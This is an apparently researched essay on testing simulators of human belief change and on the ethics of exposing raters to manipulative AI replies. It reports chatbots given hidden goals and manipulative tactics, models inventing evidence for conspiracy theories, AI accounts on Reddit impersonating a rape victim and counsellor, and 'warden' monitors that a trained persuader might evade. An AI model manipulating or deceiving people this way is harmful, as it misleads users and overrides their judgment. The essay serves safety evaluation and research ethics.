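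For the human-likeness score, GPT-5.4 read a dialogue along with the target's belief ratings and judged how human they looked. The network scored as high as real people, and both language-model targets scored about 15 points lower. This is weak evidence that the network predicts belief change. If one message would move people by 20 points and another by 2, a simulator could predict the reverse and each transcript could still look human, since some people do move by 20 points and others by 2. The judge also comes from the same model family as the model that wrote the network's replies, which may have raised their score relative to replies from real people.

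Replay error compares simulated belief changes with human outcomes. For a single proposition, about social media, 84 people rated both the proposition and the related beliefs before and after a dialogue. The researchers started each simulator from a participant's initial beliefs, ran it three times, and compared the outcomes with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. The error combines the final belief in the proposition with the final values of the related beliefs and how far they changed.

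The network's error was 0.25 points smaller than the plain model's on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result, and such a small difference on one proposition can't establish which simulator is better. All three simulators also came slightly closer to the human outcomes than the held-out people did. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a simulator that stays near the average avoids the extremes that make one person a poor predictor of another.

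The same 84 people moved an average of 23 points toward the persuader's side, but they fell into two groups, with 44 people moving by about 4 points and 40 by about 44. A simulator that predicted 23 points for everyone would have the right mean but would be wrong by around 20 points for a typical member of either group. The distribution could matter to the company's safety team. A message that moves every reader by 4 points has the same average effect as one that moves 5% of readers by 80 points and the rest not at all, but the second message is probably much more dangerous.

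The remaining tests have no human data for comparison. To measure bias by stance, Moore and colleagues paired dialogues in which the persuader argued for a proposition with mirror-image dialogues in which it argued against. In one pair about whether felons should regain the right to vote, the model with the description went from 1% to 93% when GPT-5 argued in favour. When GPT-5 argued against, the model started at 99% and stayed there. A gap that large looks like a fault in the simulator, but people may also be easier to move in one direction on some topics, so the simulator should match the gap found in people, which may not be zero.

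The plain model and the model with the description both moved more for a persuader that only restates its claim than for GPT-5, while the network did the opposite. The network's good result is probably due largely to its design, because a bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority, and so the rule gives it little force. This is sensible, but it doesn't confirm that the network matches people on messages that do contain an argument.

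The choice of simulator also changes which persuader looks most persuasive. When six persuaders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, argued about all 27 propositions, the restating persuader came last against the network, but second against one language-model target and first against the other. People's ranking can match at most one of these three rankings. A company that trained a chatbot to persuade the plain model might produce one that mostly repeats itself, and one that used the plain model to look for dangerous persuaders might flag the wrong ones.

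These experiments involved real attempts at persuasion, and GPT-5's instructions even allowed it to lie. But its messages were at most 300 characters, and participants knew they were in a persuasive dialogue. The simulators ran on 27 ordinary debate topics, but the replay test covered only one of them, so its result is untested even on the other 26.

### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

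The effect of a persuasive message is the difference between what people believe after reading it and what they would have believed without it. Suppose people who read a neutral message average 50 on some belief, and people who read a persuasive one average 53, so the effect is 3 points. One simulator predicts 52 for both groups, so its averages are off by only 2 points and 1 point, but it predicts no effect. Another predicts 40 and 43, so both its averages are off by 10 points, but it predicts the effect exactly.

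Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often realism and accuracy diverge in this way. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries were given one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models used each participant's profile to predict their belief in climate change, their support for climate policy and what they did for the environment.

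The models' predictions for individuals were off by 24 to 26 points on average, close to the 23 to 24 points for two standard regression methods fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between a model's error on individual answers and its error on effects was only 0.10.

Choosing a simulator by how realistic its answers are can make its predicted effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose among prompts using data from people who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers, which included examples from similar respondents, increased the error in predicted effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people did, the error rose from 8 to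 44 points. Another prompt, which asked the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and actions, reduced the error in 8 of 9 combinations, but choosing by realism would not have consistently selected it.

The models were particularly poor at predicting behaviour. Among people, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action. In GPT-4o mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. The model apparently predicted that people who agree with a message will act on it. For the company, this means a simulator could correctly predict how much a reply increases a user's fear of cancelling and still be wrong about whether they cancel.

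Li and Ji also edited some of the messages by rewording them, removing their persuasive force or reversing it. Reversing a message about scientific consensus lowered GPT-4o mini's predicted effect on belief by 4.5 points, which is the expected direction. But removing the persuasive force raised the predicted effect on action by 3.5 points, while reversing it lowered the effect by 1.3. The model's predictions therefore changed with the text, but not consistently with the argument.

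### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models do much better at predicting which of several messages will have the larger average effect. The psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments with nearly 120,000 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones but were about twice as large, as the economist Steve Bickley explains in a commentary. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

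This success is consistent with the modest correlations in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, because averages are easier to predict than individual changes. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, so one person's change can be far from the average for reasons unrelated to the message. In a group of 500 people, those differences mostly cancel, and the average has a standard error of about 1 point.

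Predictions can also correlate highly with people's actual belief change and still be much too large or too small. Suppose replies in tiers 0, 1 and 2 move people by 1, 4 and 9 points on average, and the company's simulator predicts 2, 8 and 18. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the real effect. The company could correct these predictions by halving them. Halving a predicted effect of 40 points for a withheld reply would give 20, but that estimate is accurate only if the simulator exaggerates severe manipulation by the same factor as mild manipulation.

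Accuracy also depends on the subject. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted 78% of outcomes in 276 real-world economics experiments, but the predictions were worse for experiments that involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Predictions are also less accurate for interactions, which are effects that differ between groups or situations, such as a message that frightens parents but not other readers. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A manipulator who tailors messages to the reader relies on these differences.

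Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write anti-vaccine messages and still help someone choose the most effective ones from a list. Being able to pick out effective messages makes simulators of harmful persuasion risky to distribute, but also useful to a safety team deciding which messages to examine first.

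In all of these studies, researchers could check the predictions because somebody had run the experiment. The simulated participants were new, and many of the messages may have been new to the model, but the messages were of a kind that an ethics board lets researchers show to thousands of people.

### From tested vaccine posts to thousands of others

*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) estimated effects for material that its participants had not seen. It combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links about vaccines affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million US users.

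To extrapolate, the researchers needed a feature of the text that predicted its effect on people. The best predictor was how strongly a story implied that vaccines are a health risk, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. A story's total impact depended on this persuasive effect and on how many people saw it. Allen says in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* that the method gives an estimate for each piece of content on Facebook.

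The researchers concluded that vaccine-sceptical stories not flagged by fact-checkers had 46 times the impact of those flagged as misinformation. MIT Sloan (2024) explains that the unflagged stories were less persuasive but reached far more people. For example, if an unflagged story had a quarter of a flagged story's effect per view, the unflagged stories would need 184 times as many views to produce that ratio.

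The main conclusion can hold even with fairly large prediction errors. If the model overestimated the effect of every unflagged story by a factor of two, the ratio would still be 23. The estimate for any single story is much less reliable, because a story can influence readers through something other than the health risks it implies. The outcome was also what people said they intended to do, and Li and Ji's results suggest that a change in attitude may not lead to a change in behaviour.

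The untested stories were fairly close to the tested ones, with the same subject and platform. Nothing about them prevented researchers from checking the predictions by showing participants a further sample. Most of the untested stories probably implied about as much risk as some story that people had already read.

The company could use the same method within its permitted tiers. It might find that a reply's effect depends mainly on how strongly it implies the user will lose something, and then score thousands of unrated replies on that feature. For withheld replies, it would have to extend the relationship to stronger implications than any rater has seen, or to techniques the feature doesn't capture. Like using a proxy validation set, this assumes that the mechanism stays the same.

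### Five tests for a simulator of belief change

These studies suggest what the company should check before it uses a simulator to predict belief change. Suppose it asks people to rate the statement "I would lose something important if I cancelled" from 0 to 100 before and after they read a permitted reply, and gives other people a neutral reply for comparison. It can then run five tests, separately in each tier:

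- Size. The simulator should predict the average change and also how widely people differ. Its errors should be smaller than those of a rule that predicts no change for anyone.
- Direction. It should predict which replies backfire. If 90% of replies move readers toward the chatbot's goal, a simulator that always predicts success is right 90% of the time, so the test needs enough failures to reveal this.
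- Bias by stance. The company matches people who start at 20 and read a case for the statement with people who start at 80 and read a case against it. If the first group moves by 15 points and the second by 5, the simulator should reproduce the 10-point gap.
- Response to empty arguments. People and the simulator both read a reply that merely repeats its claim, one with the reasons removed and one with the reasons reversed. These are mostly harmless to show, so the company has little excuse for leaving people out.
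- Ranking of persuaders. Several chatbots write replies, and the simulator should put them in the same order as people's belief changes do. One of the chatbots should be trained against the simulator, because it is the most likely to have found replies that the simulator overrates.

The company should repeat each test with small changes to the simulator's instructions. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ferrara (2026) found that minor changes to how a prompt described the simulated people or the rules of a game shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The change that caused this shift in one model caused a shift of only 1 point in another, so each simulator needs its own robustness check.

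Precise comparisons with real people need large samples. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, it takes about 465 people to estimate the average change within 2 points at 95% confidence. With 32 people, the size of one of Moore and colleagues' main groups, the margin of error would be nearly 8 points. Comparing two persuaders to within 2 points takes about 930 people per persuader, so ranking six would take about 5,600 people. In tier 2, the company would be showing moderately manipulative replies to most of them.

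## When exposing raters to manipulative content can be justified

None of the tests so far shows raters anything more severe than tier 2. The company set that limit itself and, illegal material aside, could show some withheld replies to adults who agree to read them. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. If the simulator overrates some withheld replies, training will lead the chatbot to write more like them, and many users will read them.
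2. Ratings of permitted replies can't establish how often the simulator makes this mistake.
3. Ratings of a few withheld replies would reveal a high error rate.
4. The company would change its plans if it found one.
5. The harm to raters would be much smaller than the harm to users it prevented, and no safer method would provide the same information.

If all five are true, the company has a good reason to show raters some withheld replies.

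Premises 2 and 3 follow from the arithmetic of random checks. The case for premise 1 depends on scale. Suppose the chatbot sends a million replies a day and one in 1,000 is as manipulative as the withheld ones. Then 1,000 people a day read such a reply without having agreed to it, and nobody explains to them afterwards what it did. Raters, by contrast, would choose to take part, be paid and get an explanation. The premise is weaker if the company can reliably recognise and block these replies.

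Premise 4 is easy to overlook. If the company would use the simulator regardless of what the raters said, or has already decided not to trust it on manipulative replies, showing those replies to raters can't prevent any harm, and even mild exposure is hard to defend.

Most objections concern premise 5. People can't easily consent to manipulation without being told about it, and telling them may spoil the test. The effects may outlast the study. The raters also take a risk for the benefit of other people, including the company's shareholders.

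### Research ethics and the problem of consent

Many discussions of research ethics start from three principles that a US national commission set out in the 1979 *Belmont Report*. *Respect for persons* means letting people make their own informed choices and protecting those who are less able to. *Beneficence* means avoiding harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

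Beneficence supports arguments both for and against exposing raters to manipulative content. The commission cites the physiologist Claude Bernard's view that one shouldn't injure one person whatever the benefit to others, but adds that researchers can't avoid harm without learning what is harmful, which may put people at risk. The principles don't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the commission acknowledges that they can conflict.

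According to the Belmont Report's principle of respect for persons, it is disrespectful to withhold information that someone needs to make a considered judgment, unless there are compelling reasons. Athabasca University's *Principle E* objects that deceived participants might have refused to take part if they had known the truth. But a rater who consents knowing that a particular reply will exploit their fear of losing family photos may not react as an ordinary user would.

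This problem is less serious if the company wants raters' considered judgments, because it can then tell them everything beforehand. It needs raters who don't know what is coming only if it wants their reactions.

Raters can consent to a range of possibilities. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help, such as which of two candidates to hire. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. The other two used an honest AI, partly to make participants less likely to suspect manipulation. Participants consented at the start, learned about the design at the end and could then withdraw their data.

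The company could similarly tell raters that some of the replies they read will try to manipulate them, without saying which. This may still put them on their guard, but the company can measure the effect by giving the warning to half of its tier 2 raters and comparing their ratings with those of the other half. If the warning lowered approval by three percentage points in tier 2, the company could use that figure as a starting point for correcting the ratings of withheld replies, though the warning might have a larger or smaller effect on those ratings.

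Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce psychologists' rules for deception in research. The study's expected value must justify the deception, and there must be no workable alternative that avoids it. Researchers must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. They may not deceive participants about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

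Benefits can't justify breaking that last rule. Reading the family-photos reply and learning ten minutes later that the photos were never at risk is unlikely to cause severe distress, but a reply that tries to convince a lonely user that their friends despise them might well cause it. Under these rules, the company couldn't show the second reply to an unsuspecting rater even once, but it could still ask for considered judgments from people who know what they are about to read.

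### More than 10,000 people in three countries

The largest of these studies with consent comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Each study went as follows:

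1. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one.
2. About a third of them read information cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these conversations, its instructions also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
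3. Participants gave their opinion again.
4. They then had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.
5. They watched a debriefing video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood it.

The funds, dietary supplements and charities in the studies were all fictitious. The researchers prevented participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the charities. DeepMind's internal review board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

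On public policy, both kinds of conversation changed opinions more than the cards did. Gemini was most effective in finance, where it led more participants than the cards did to reverse their preference and stake their bonus on their chosen investment. It was least effective in health, where participants who talked to Gemini without manipulative instructions were less likely than card readers to become firmer in their view.

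In the public policy studies, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't, but the effects on participants did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion. A company that decides which replies to withhold by counting such tactics may therefore be withholding some replies unnecessarily, and could find out only by having people rate them.

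Akbulut and colleagues state that experiments can't defensibly cause people real harm. They used small, apparent harms, such as a bad choice between two invented supplements, as an indicator of larger ones. Their study is therefore a proxy too, and its data from 10,101 participants don't show how people respond when the stakes are high. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, adds that the company is still exploring how to test higher-stakes cases ethically, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

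The results also make the principle of justice harder to apply. Of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or US, 22 showed a significant difference. Researchers who test only British and American participants therefore won't know how well the model manipulates users in India, even though it may seem exploitative to test manipulation on crowd workers there for the benefit of a company in California or London.

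Simulated participants couldn't have replaced the real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations with synthetic users, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with people, probably because the synthetic users behaved differently.

### Whether a debrief undoes the effect

Debriefing is supposed to explain the study's real purpose and remove any harmful effects of the deception, according to a definition in Athabasca University's *Principle H*. A quiz can confirm that participants understood the deception, but not that their opinions have recovered.

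The best evidence on the second aim comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and MIT's ethics committee classed the research as exempt, a category usually meant for low-risk studies.

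The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Its arguments for a theory raised belief by an average of 13.6 points, and its arguments against the theory lowered belief by an average of 12.1. The standard GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. Of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

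Everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory went through a two-stage debrief. They first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. After the debrief, average belief was 5.8 points lower than before the experiment in the first study, and 3.2 points lower in the second. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the debrief.

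Debriefing raters works much better than a written notice alone would suggest. It also lets the company collect two ratings it needs anyway, a reaction before the debrief and something closer to a considered judgment after it, so a single viewing could test a simulator against both.

However, Costello and colleagues took the last rating straight after the debrief, so it can't show whether the correction lasted. Average belief can also end below its starting level even if the debrief failed for some people. If 90% of participants ended 10 points below their starting belief and 10% ended 30 points above it, the average would be 6 points below. The first conversation also raised belief in other conspiracy theories and increased trust in AI, but the final rating covered only the theory that the participant had discussed.

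Costello and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal has since flagged a mismatch between the manuscript and its published analysis, and the researchers report that a reanalysis gives essentially the same results. If these effects last, the effects of a good debrief may last too, but so may any effects of the manipulative content that the debrief leaves uncorrected.

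A debrief that rebuts false claims also has little to rebut when the manipulation consists of true ones. In the second experiment, even the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, presumably through selective emphasis and missing context. The company could easily correct the family-photos reply by telling raters that cancelling deletes nothing. It would be harder to undo the effect of a reply that mentions only true facts but leaves the rater vaguely uneasy about cancelling.

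### An experiment without consent

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificiality of such studies by not telling people they were in one. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The team's anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the accounts replied to 1,061 posts. After excluding deleted posts, the team analyzed the remaining 478.

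The AI's comments earned a delta 18% of the time when another model had first inferred the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and 17% of the time without this information. Ordinary users' comments earned one 3% of the time. No user said they suspected that an AI had written the comments.

Some accounts pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal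 warning but called the risks minimal.

The team wrote in its summary that the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and recommended a better justification, as much information for participants as possible, and full compliance with the platform's rules. These recommendations were not binding. In its instructions to the model that profiled users, the team falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

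It's doubtful that the covert design was the team's only option, though it did avoid the problem that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method avoids deceiving users, though it can't measure deltas from live ones.

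Because the experiment was covert, it also couldn't offer the protections that the consented studies did. Nobody could decline or leave, and a user who changed their mind in November because of an invented life story got no explanation until the following spring at the earliest. People who only read the discussions were exposed too, and researchers can't debrief readers they can't identify. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said the forum itself was also harmed, because its members can no longer be confident that they are arguing with people. Asking each user for consent wouldn't have addressed that harm, so researchers who work in a community also need to consult its representatives.

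The forum's users had taken the risk, but the team eventually decided not to publish its results, so the public got little more than a summary.

### Twenty viewings or 299

The company needs very few people compared with these studies. Twenty error-free viewings would put an upper limit of 14% on the simulator's error rate, and 299 would lower that limit to 1%. Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories to roughly 2,000 people. The company mainly has to justify the severity of the replies, but the number of viewings still matters. If the debrief failed for one rater in 50, 20 viewings would leave an average of 0.4 people with a false belief, and 299 would leave about six.

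The company can reduce both figures by showing the replies one at a time and stopping at the first wrong prediction. If the true error rate is w and the limit is n viewings, the average number of viewings is

(1 − (1 − w)^n) / w

and the simulator passes with probability (1 − w)^n:

| True error rate on withheld replies | Average viewings, limit 20 | Chance of passing, limit 20 | Average viewings, limit 299 | Chance of passing, limit 299 |
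|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | under 0.1% | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 6 | 4% | 7 | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 13 | 36% | 20 | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 18 | 82% | 95 | 5% |
| 0% | 20 | 100% | 299 | 100% |

A very bad simulator fails after a handful of viewings under either limit. The longer test exposes many people only if the simulator is good, and it is worth running only if the company needs to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 5% or 10% error rate.

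Whether showing raters manipulative replies is justified depends on what the simulator is for. A safety team that wants a rough estimate of how many withheld replies readers would approve of can probably manage with 20 viewings. A company that wants to optimise a chatbot against the simulator needs far more certainty than even 299 viewings provide. Withheld replies make up 2% of the total, so a 1% error rate on them would affect 0.02% of all replies. Suppose the simulator scored all of these above every permitted reply. If the company then kept the best of 1,000 replies to each prompt, it would pick an overrated one 1 − 0.9998^1000, or about 18%, of the time. With an error rate of 14%, it would pick one about 94% of the time. The extra 279 viewings are informative, but they can't make strong optimisation safe, which weakens the case for asking people to do them.

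After drawing the 20 replies at random, the company could also show them in order of severity, mildest first, with each rater reading only one. The company would stop if a rater was badly upset or if a debrief failed to restore a rater's original belief. The limit on the error rate would then apply only to replies as mild as those the raters saw, but the company would have learned something about its debrief before using it on anything worse.

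Screening raters involves a similar trade-off. Excluding people who are easily swayed seems right, but it removes those a manipulative chatbot would affect most. Costello and colleagues estimated that the difference in effect between an AI arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further. If the company admitted only sceptical raters, its ratings would again lack coverage, this time of people rather than replies. It would have to weigh that loss against the Belmont principle of protecting people who are less able to protect themselves.

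### Training AIs to manipulate people

A more ambitious proposal treats exposure as a way to build defences. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?*, an essay from October 2022, suggests the following procedure for each new generation of AI:

1. In a secure setting, developers train a "persuader" to convince people of statements that the developers know to be true or false, using manipulation if it helps.
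2. An "analyser" studies the conversations and describes the techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. Developers train narrow "detectors" to recognise each technique.
4. The detectors warn users, help people judge debates between AIs, and penalise manipulation in training.

Developers would release the detectors but never the persuader. The detectors would already be able to recognize the tricks that a released model might develop on its own.

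This would make premise 5 more plausible, since each exposure could protect people from a technique as well as test a simulator. But the essay also suggests that participants should ideally be the people who normally oversee the AI, and that they shouldn't realise deception is more likely than usual. Without some general consent beforehand, that would repeat a central mistake of the Zurich experiment. Employees may also find it hard to refuse. The Belmont commission had a similar worry about prisoners, who might volunteer under subtle pressure.

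The essay lists other weaknesses. People may not understand some techniques even when an AI describes them, and a model might use different ones in deployment than in testing. Some manipulation works by omission, such as never mentioning anything good about a group, and a detector can't find this in a single message. The research itself could also do harm if a powerful technique leaked before the defences were ready.

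Developers may not need a specially trained persuader to get much of the benefit. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, participants talked with an AI that had a hidden goal. Some also had a "warden", a weaker language model with no special training that read the conversation and privately warned them of suspected manipulation. The AI achieved its goal 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. However, the AI had only been told to manipulate, and one trained to do so might succeed against a warden more often.

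Warnings can also do harm. When the AI was honest, participants who had a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the appropriate decision. If 10 conversations in 1,000 are manipulative, a warden with these effects prevents 3.5 bad decisions and spoils about 85 good ones. It prevents as many bad decisions as it spoils good ones when about 20% of conversations are manipulative. This comparison overstates the harm because it treats every decision as equally important, and some of the "spoiled" decisions were sensible compromises, such as uploading one file instead of granting access to a whole folder. Still, a detector that works well in an experiment where half the conversations are manipulative could be a nuisance in ordinary use.

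### Simulators in the hands of manipulators

A simulator that accurately predicts how people respond to severe manipulation can also be used to write it. Someone could generate 1,000 messages, have the simulator score them and send only the one rated most effective, without testing any of them on people. This is an objection to the whole project, and better consent and debriefing don't address it. Premise 5 compares the harm to raters with the harm prevented, but leaves out the harm that the improved simulator could do.

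People who want to persuade others can use a crude version of this method without waiting for a validated simulator, as the Zurich team did. Its models wrote 16 candidate replies to each Reddit post, a model judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the team posted only the winner. The summary includes no comparison with unranked replies, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed to the 18% success rate.

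A manipulator can also learn by sending real people different messages and counting the responses. This takes time, and failed messages may expose the manipulator. A good simulator would remove both obstacles. It would help most with messages aimed at one person, where the manipulator has no chance to practise.

The company can limit this danger by keeping testing separate from training. If it uses the 20 ratings only to estimate the error rate, the simulator doesn't get better at predicting manipulation, and a thief would at most learn how far to trust it. Training the simulator on hundreds of ratings of withheld replies, however, may create the tool the company is worried about.

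The company can also publish the error rate without releasing the simulator or the replies. Outsiders would then have to take the result largely on trust, unless the company let an independent group repeat the test under the same restrictions. According to King, DeepMind released all the materials others need to run the same experiments as in its own study, which makes the results easier to check. Releasing materials is easier to defend when they concern invented supplements and investment funds than when they are messages chosen because they work on almost everyone.

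## Evidence from authorised viewers and people already exposed

The company could also get human judgments of withheld replies without showing them to new ordinary raters. It could have a few authorised or trained people read them, or use records of people who have already received such messages.

Viewing is most strictly restricted for child sexual abuse imagery. Researchers who build detectors for it usually can't look at any of it, because the law generally allows only the police and a few authorised bodies to hold it.

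### Building a detector without seeing the images

Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, propose a protocol built around "proxy tasks". These are harmless component tasks that researchers can work on with public data, such as estimating age or recognising a type of room. A good proxy task also imitates the constraints of police work, such as old computers and very few labelled examples. The protocol has five steps:

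1. Researchers ask the police what the real material is like and which features help to classify it.
2. They define a proxy task, with public data for training and testing.
3. They measure how well existing methods do on it.
4. They design a better method, still using only public data.
5. The police run the finished model on seized material and return the scores, which inform the next round.

Coelho and colleagues tried this with photographs of indoor scenes. Their model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with a few labelled examples of each kind of room. The comparison doesn't change the model's parameters, so the police can use the model on seized material without storing any of that material in it. This matters because people can sometimes reconstruct training data from a trained model.

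For the final test, an agent of Brazil's Federal Police labelled the type of room in 374 randomly chosen images from a police collection. The model had five reference examples of each type:

| Source of the reference examples | Accuracy on public photographs | Accuracy on police material |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the test images | 73.5% | 63.4% |
| Public photographs | 69.3% | 43.4% |

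The public test had eight types of room, but only six appeared in the police sample. Random guessing would be right more often on the police material, so the fall from 73.5% to 63.4% probably understates the loss. The 43.4% is an average across room types and isn't strictly comparable with the other figures, but the model still seems to have needed examples from the real collection. Police had warned that the bedrooms in the public photographs looked like pictures from a magazine.

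Room recognition was meant to help separate abuse images from other images. When the police used the model for this, it was right 65.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A developer with only the public test would have known that the model could recognise rooms, but not how little this helped to identify abuse images.

### Combining several component tasks

Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying by Proxy*, trained a small classifier to combine the outputs of seven existing models, which recognise features such as objects, scenes, poses, age and nudity. The police ran the seven models on a benchmark of 2,138 images, of which 836 showed abuse. No author outside law enforcement saw the images.

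Ernesto and colleagues report a headline balanced accuracy of 91.9%, the average of the accuracy on abuse images and the accuracy on all others. This was the best score among all 127 combinations of the seven models, measured on the same images they used to choose among them. On a separate fifth of the benchmark, the same combination scored 87.0% and missed 16% of the abuse images. A single general-purpose image model scored 86.1% on those images, so the component tasks added little accuracy. Their main advantage is that police can see which component influenced a decision.

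The nudity model alone scored 90.5% on the images used for choosing, but Ernesto and colleagues warn that the make-up of the benchmark may explain this. Only 286 of its 1,302 non-abuse images are adult pornography. A detector that ignored age and flagged all the abuse images and all the adult pornography could not tell the two apart, yet it would classify about 78% of the non-abuse images correctly and have a balanced accuracy of 89%.

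Authorised viewers supply real labels, but a test also needs suitable lawful material for comparison. If the company's withheld replies were all emotional and its permitted replies were mostly dry, a simulator that reacted only to emotion could look excellent. The authorised viewers should therefore also label honest replies that are just as emotional.

Unlike Coelho and colleagues, Ernesto and colleagues trained the small classifier in their system on outputs from real abuse images, and they can't distribute that classifier. They point out that even a classifier trained without such images could be dangerous if released publicly, because people could use it to search for the material.

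### What an examiner's verdict can validate

A police examiner decides whether an image belongs to a legal category rather than predicting how it would affect people, and the answer can depend on where the examiner works. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) notes that definitions of pornography may vary across countries. Detectors of abuse imagery are therefore not quite simulators of human judgment, though a company can test a simulator the way researchers test these detectors.

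Two trained readers could judge 100 of the company's withheld replies, run the simulator on a computer with no outside connection, and report only how many predictions were wrong. The developers would never receive the replies, so they couldn't train anything on them, and no crowd worker would have to read them. Because the readers would know the replies are manipulative, their verdicts would be evidence about considered judgments, not about reactions.

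Even if the readers report only a score, developers can still fit the simulator to the test. If the company submitted 127 simulators that were all wrong 15% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the best would typically be wrong on only about seven of the 100 replies, and the company might announce an error rate of 7%. The readers should keep a second set of replies for a single final test, much as Ernesto and colleagues left a fixed division of the benchmark with the police for later researchers to use.

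### UK law on authorised testing

Developers of image generators have a related problem. Testing whether a model can produce illegal images requires asking it for them, and if the safeguards fail, the test creates illegal material. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk.

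The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which became law in April, allows ministers to create a legal defence for authorised testers. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers are protected only after ministers write regulations, Parliament approves them, and a minister authorises the tester. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

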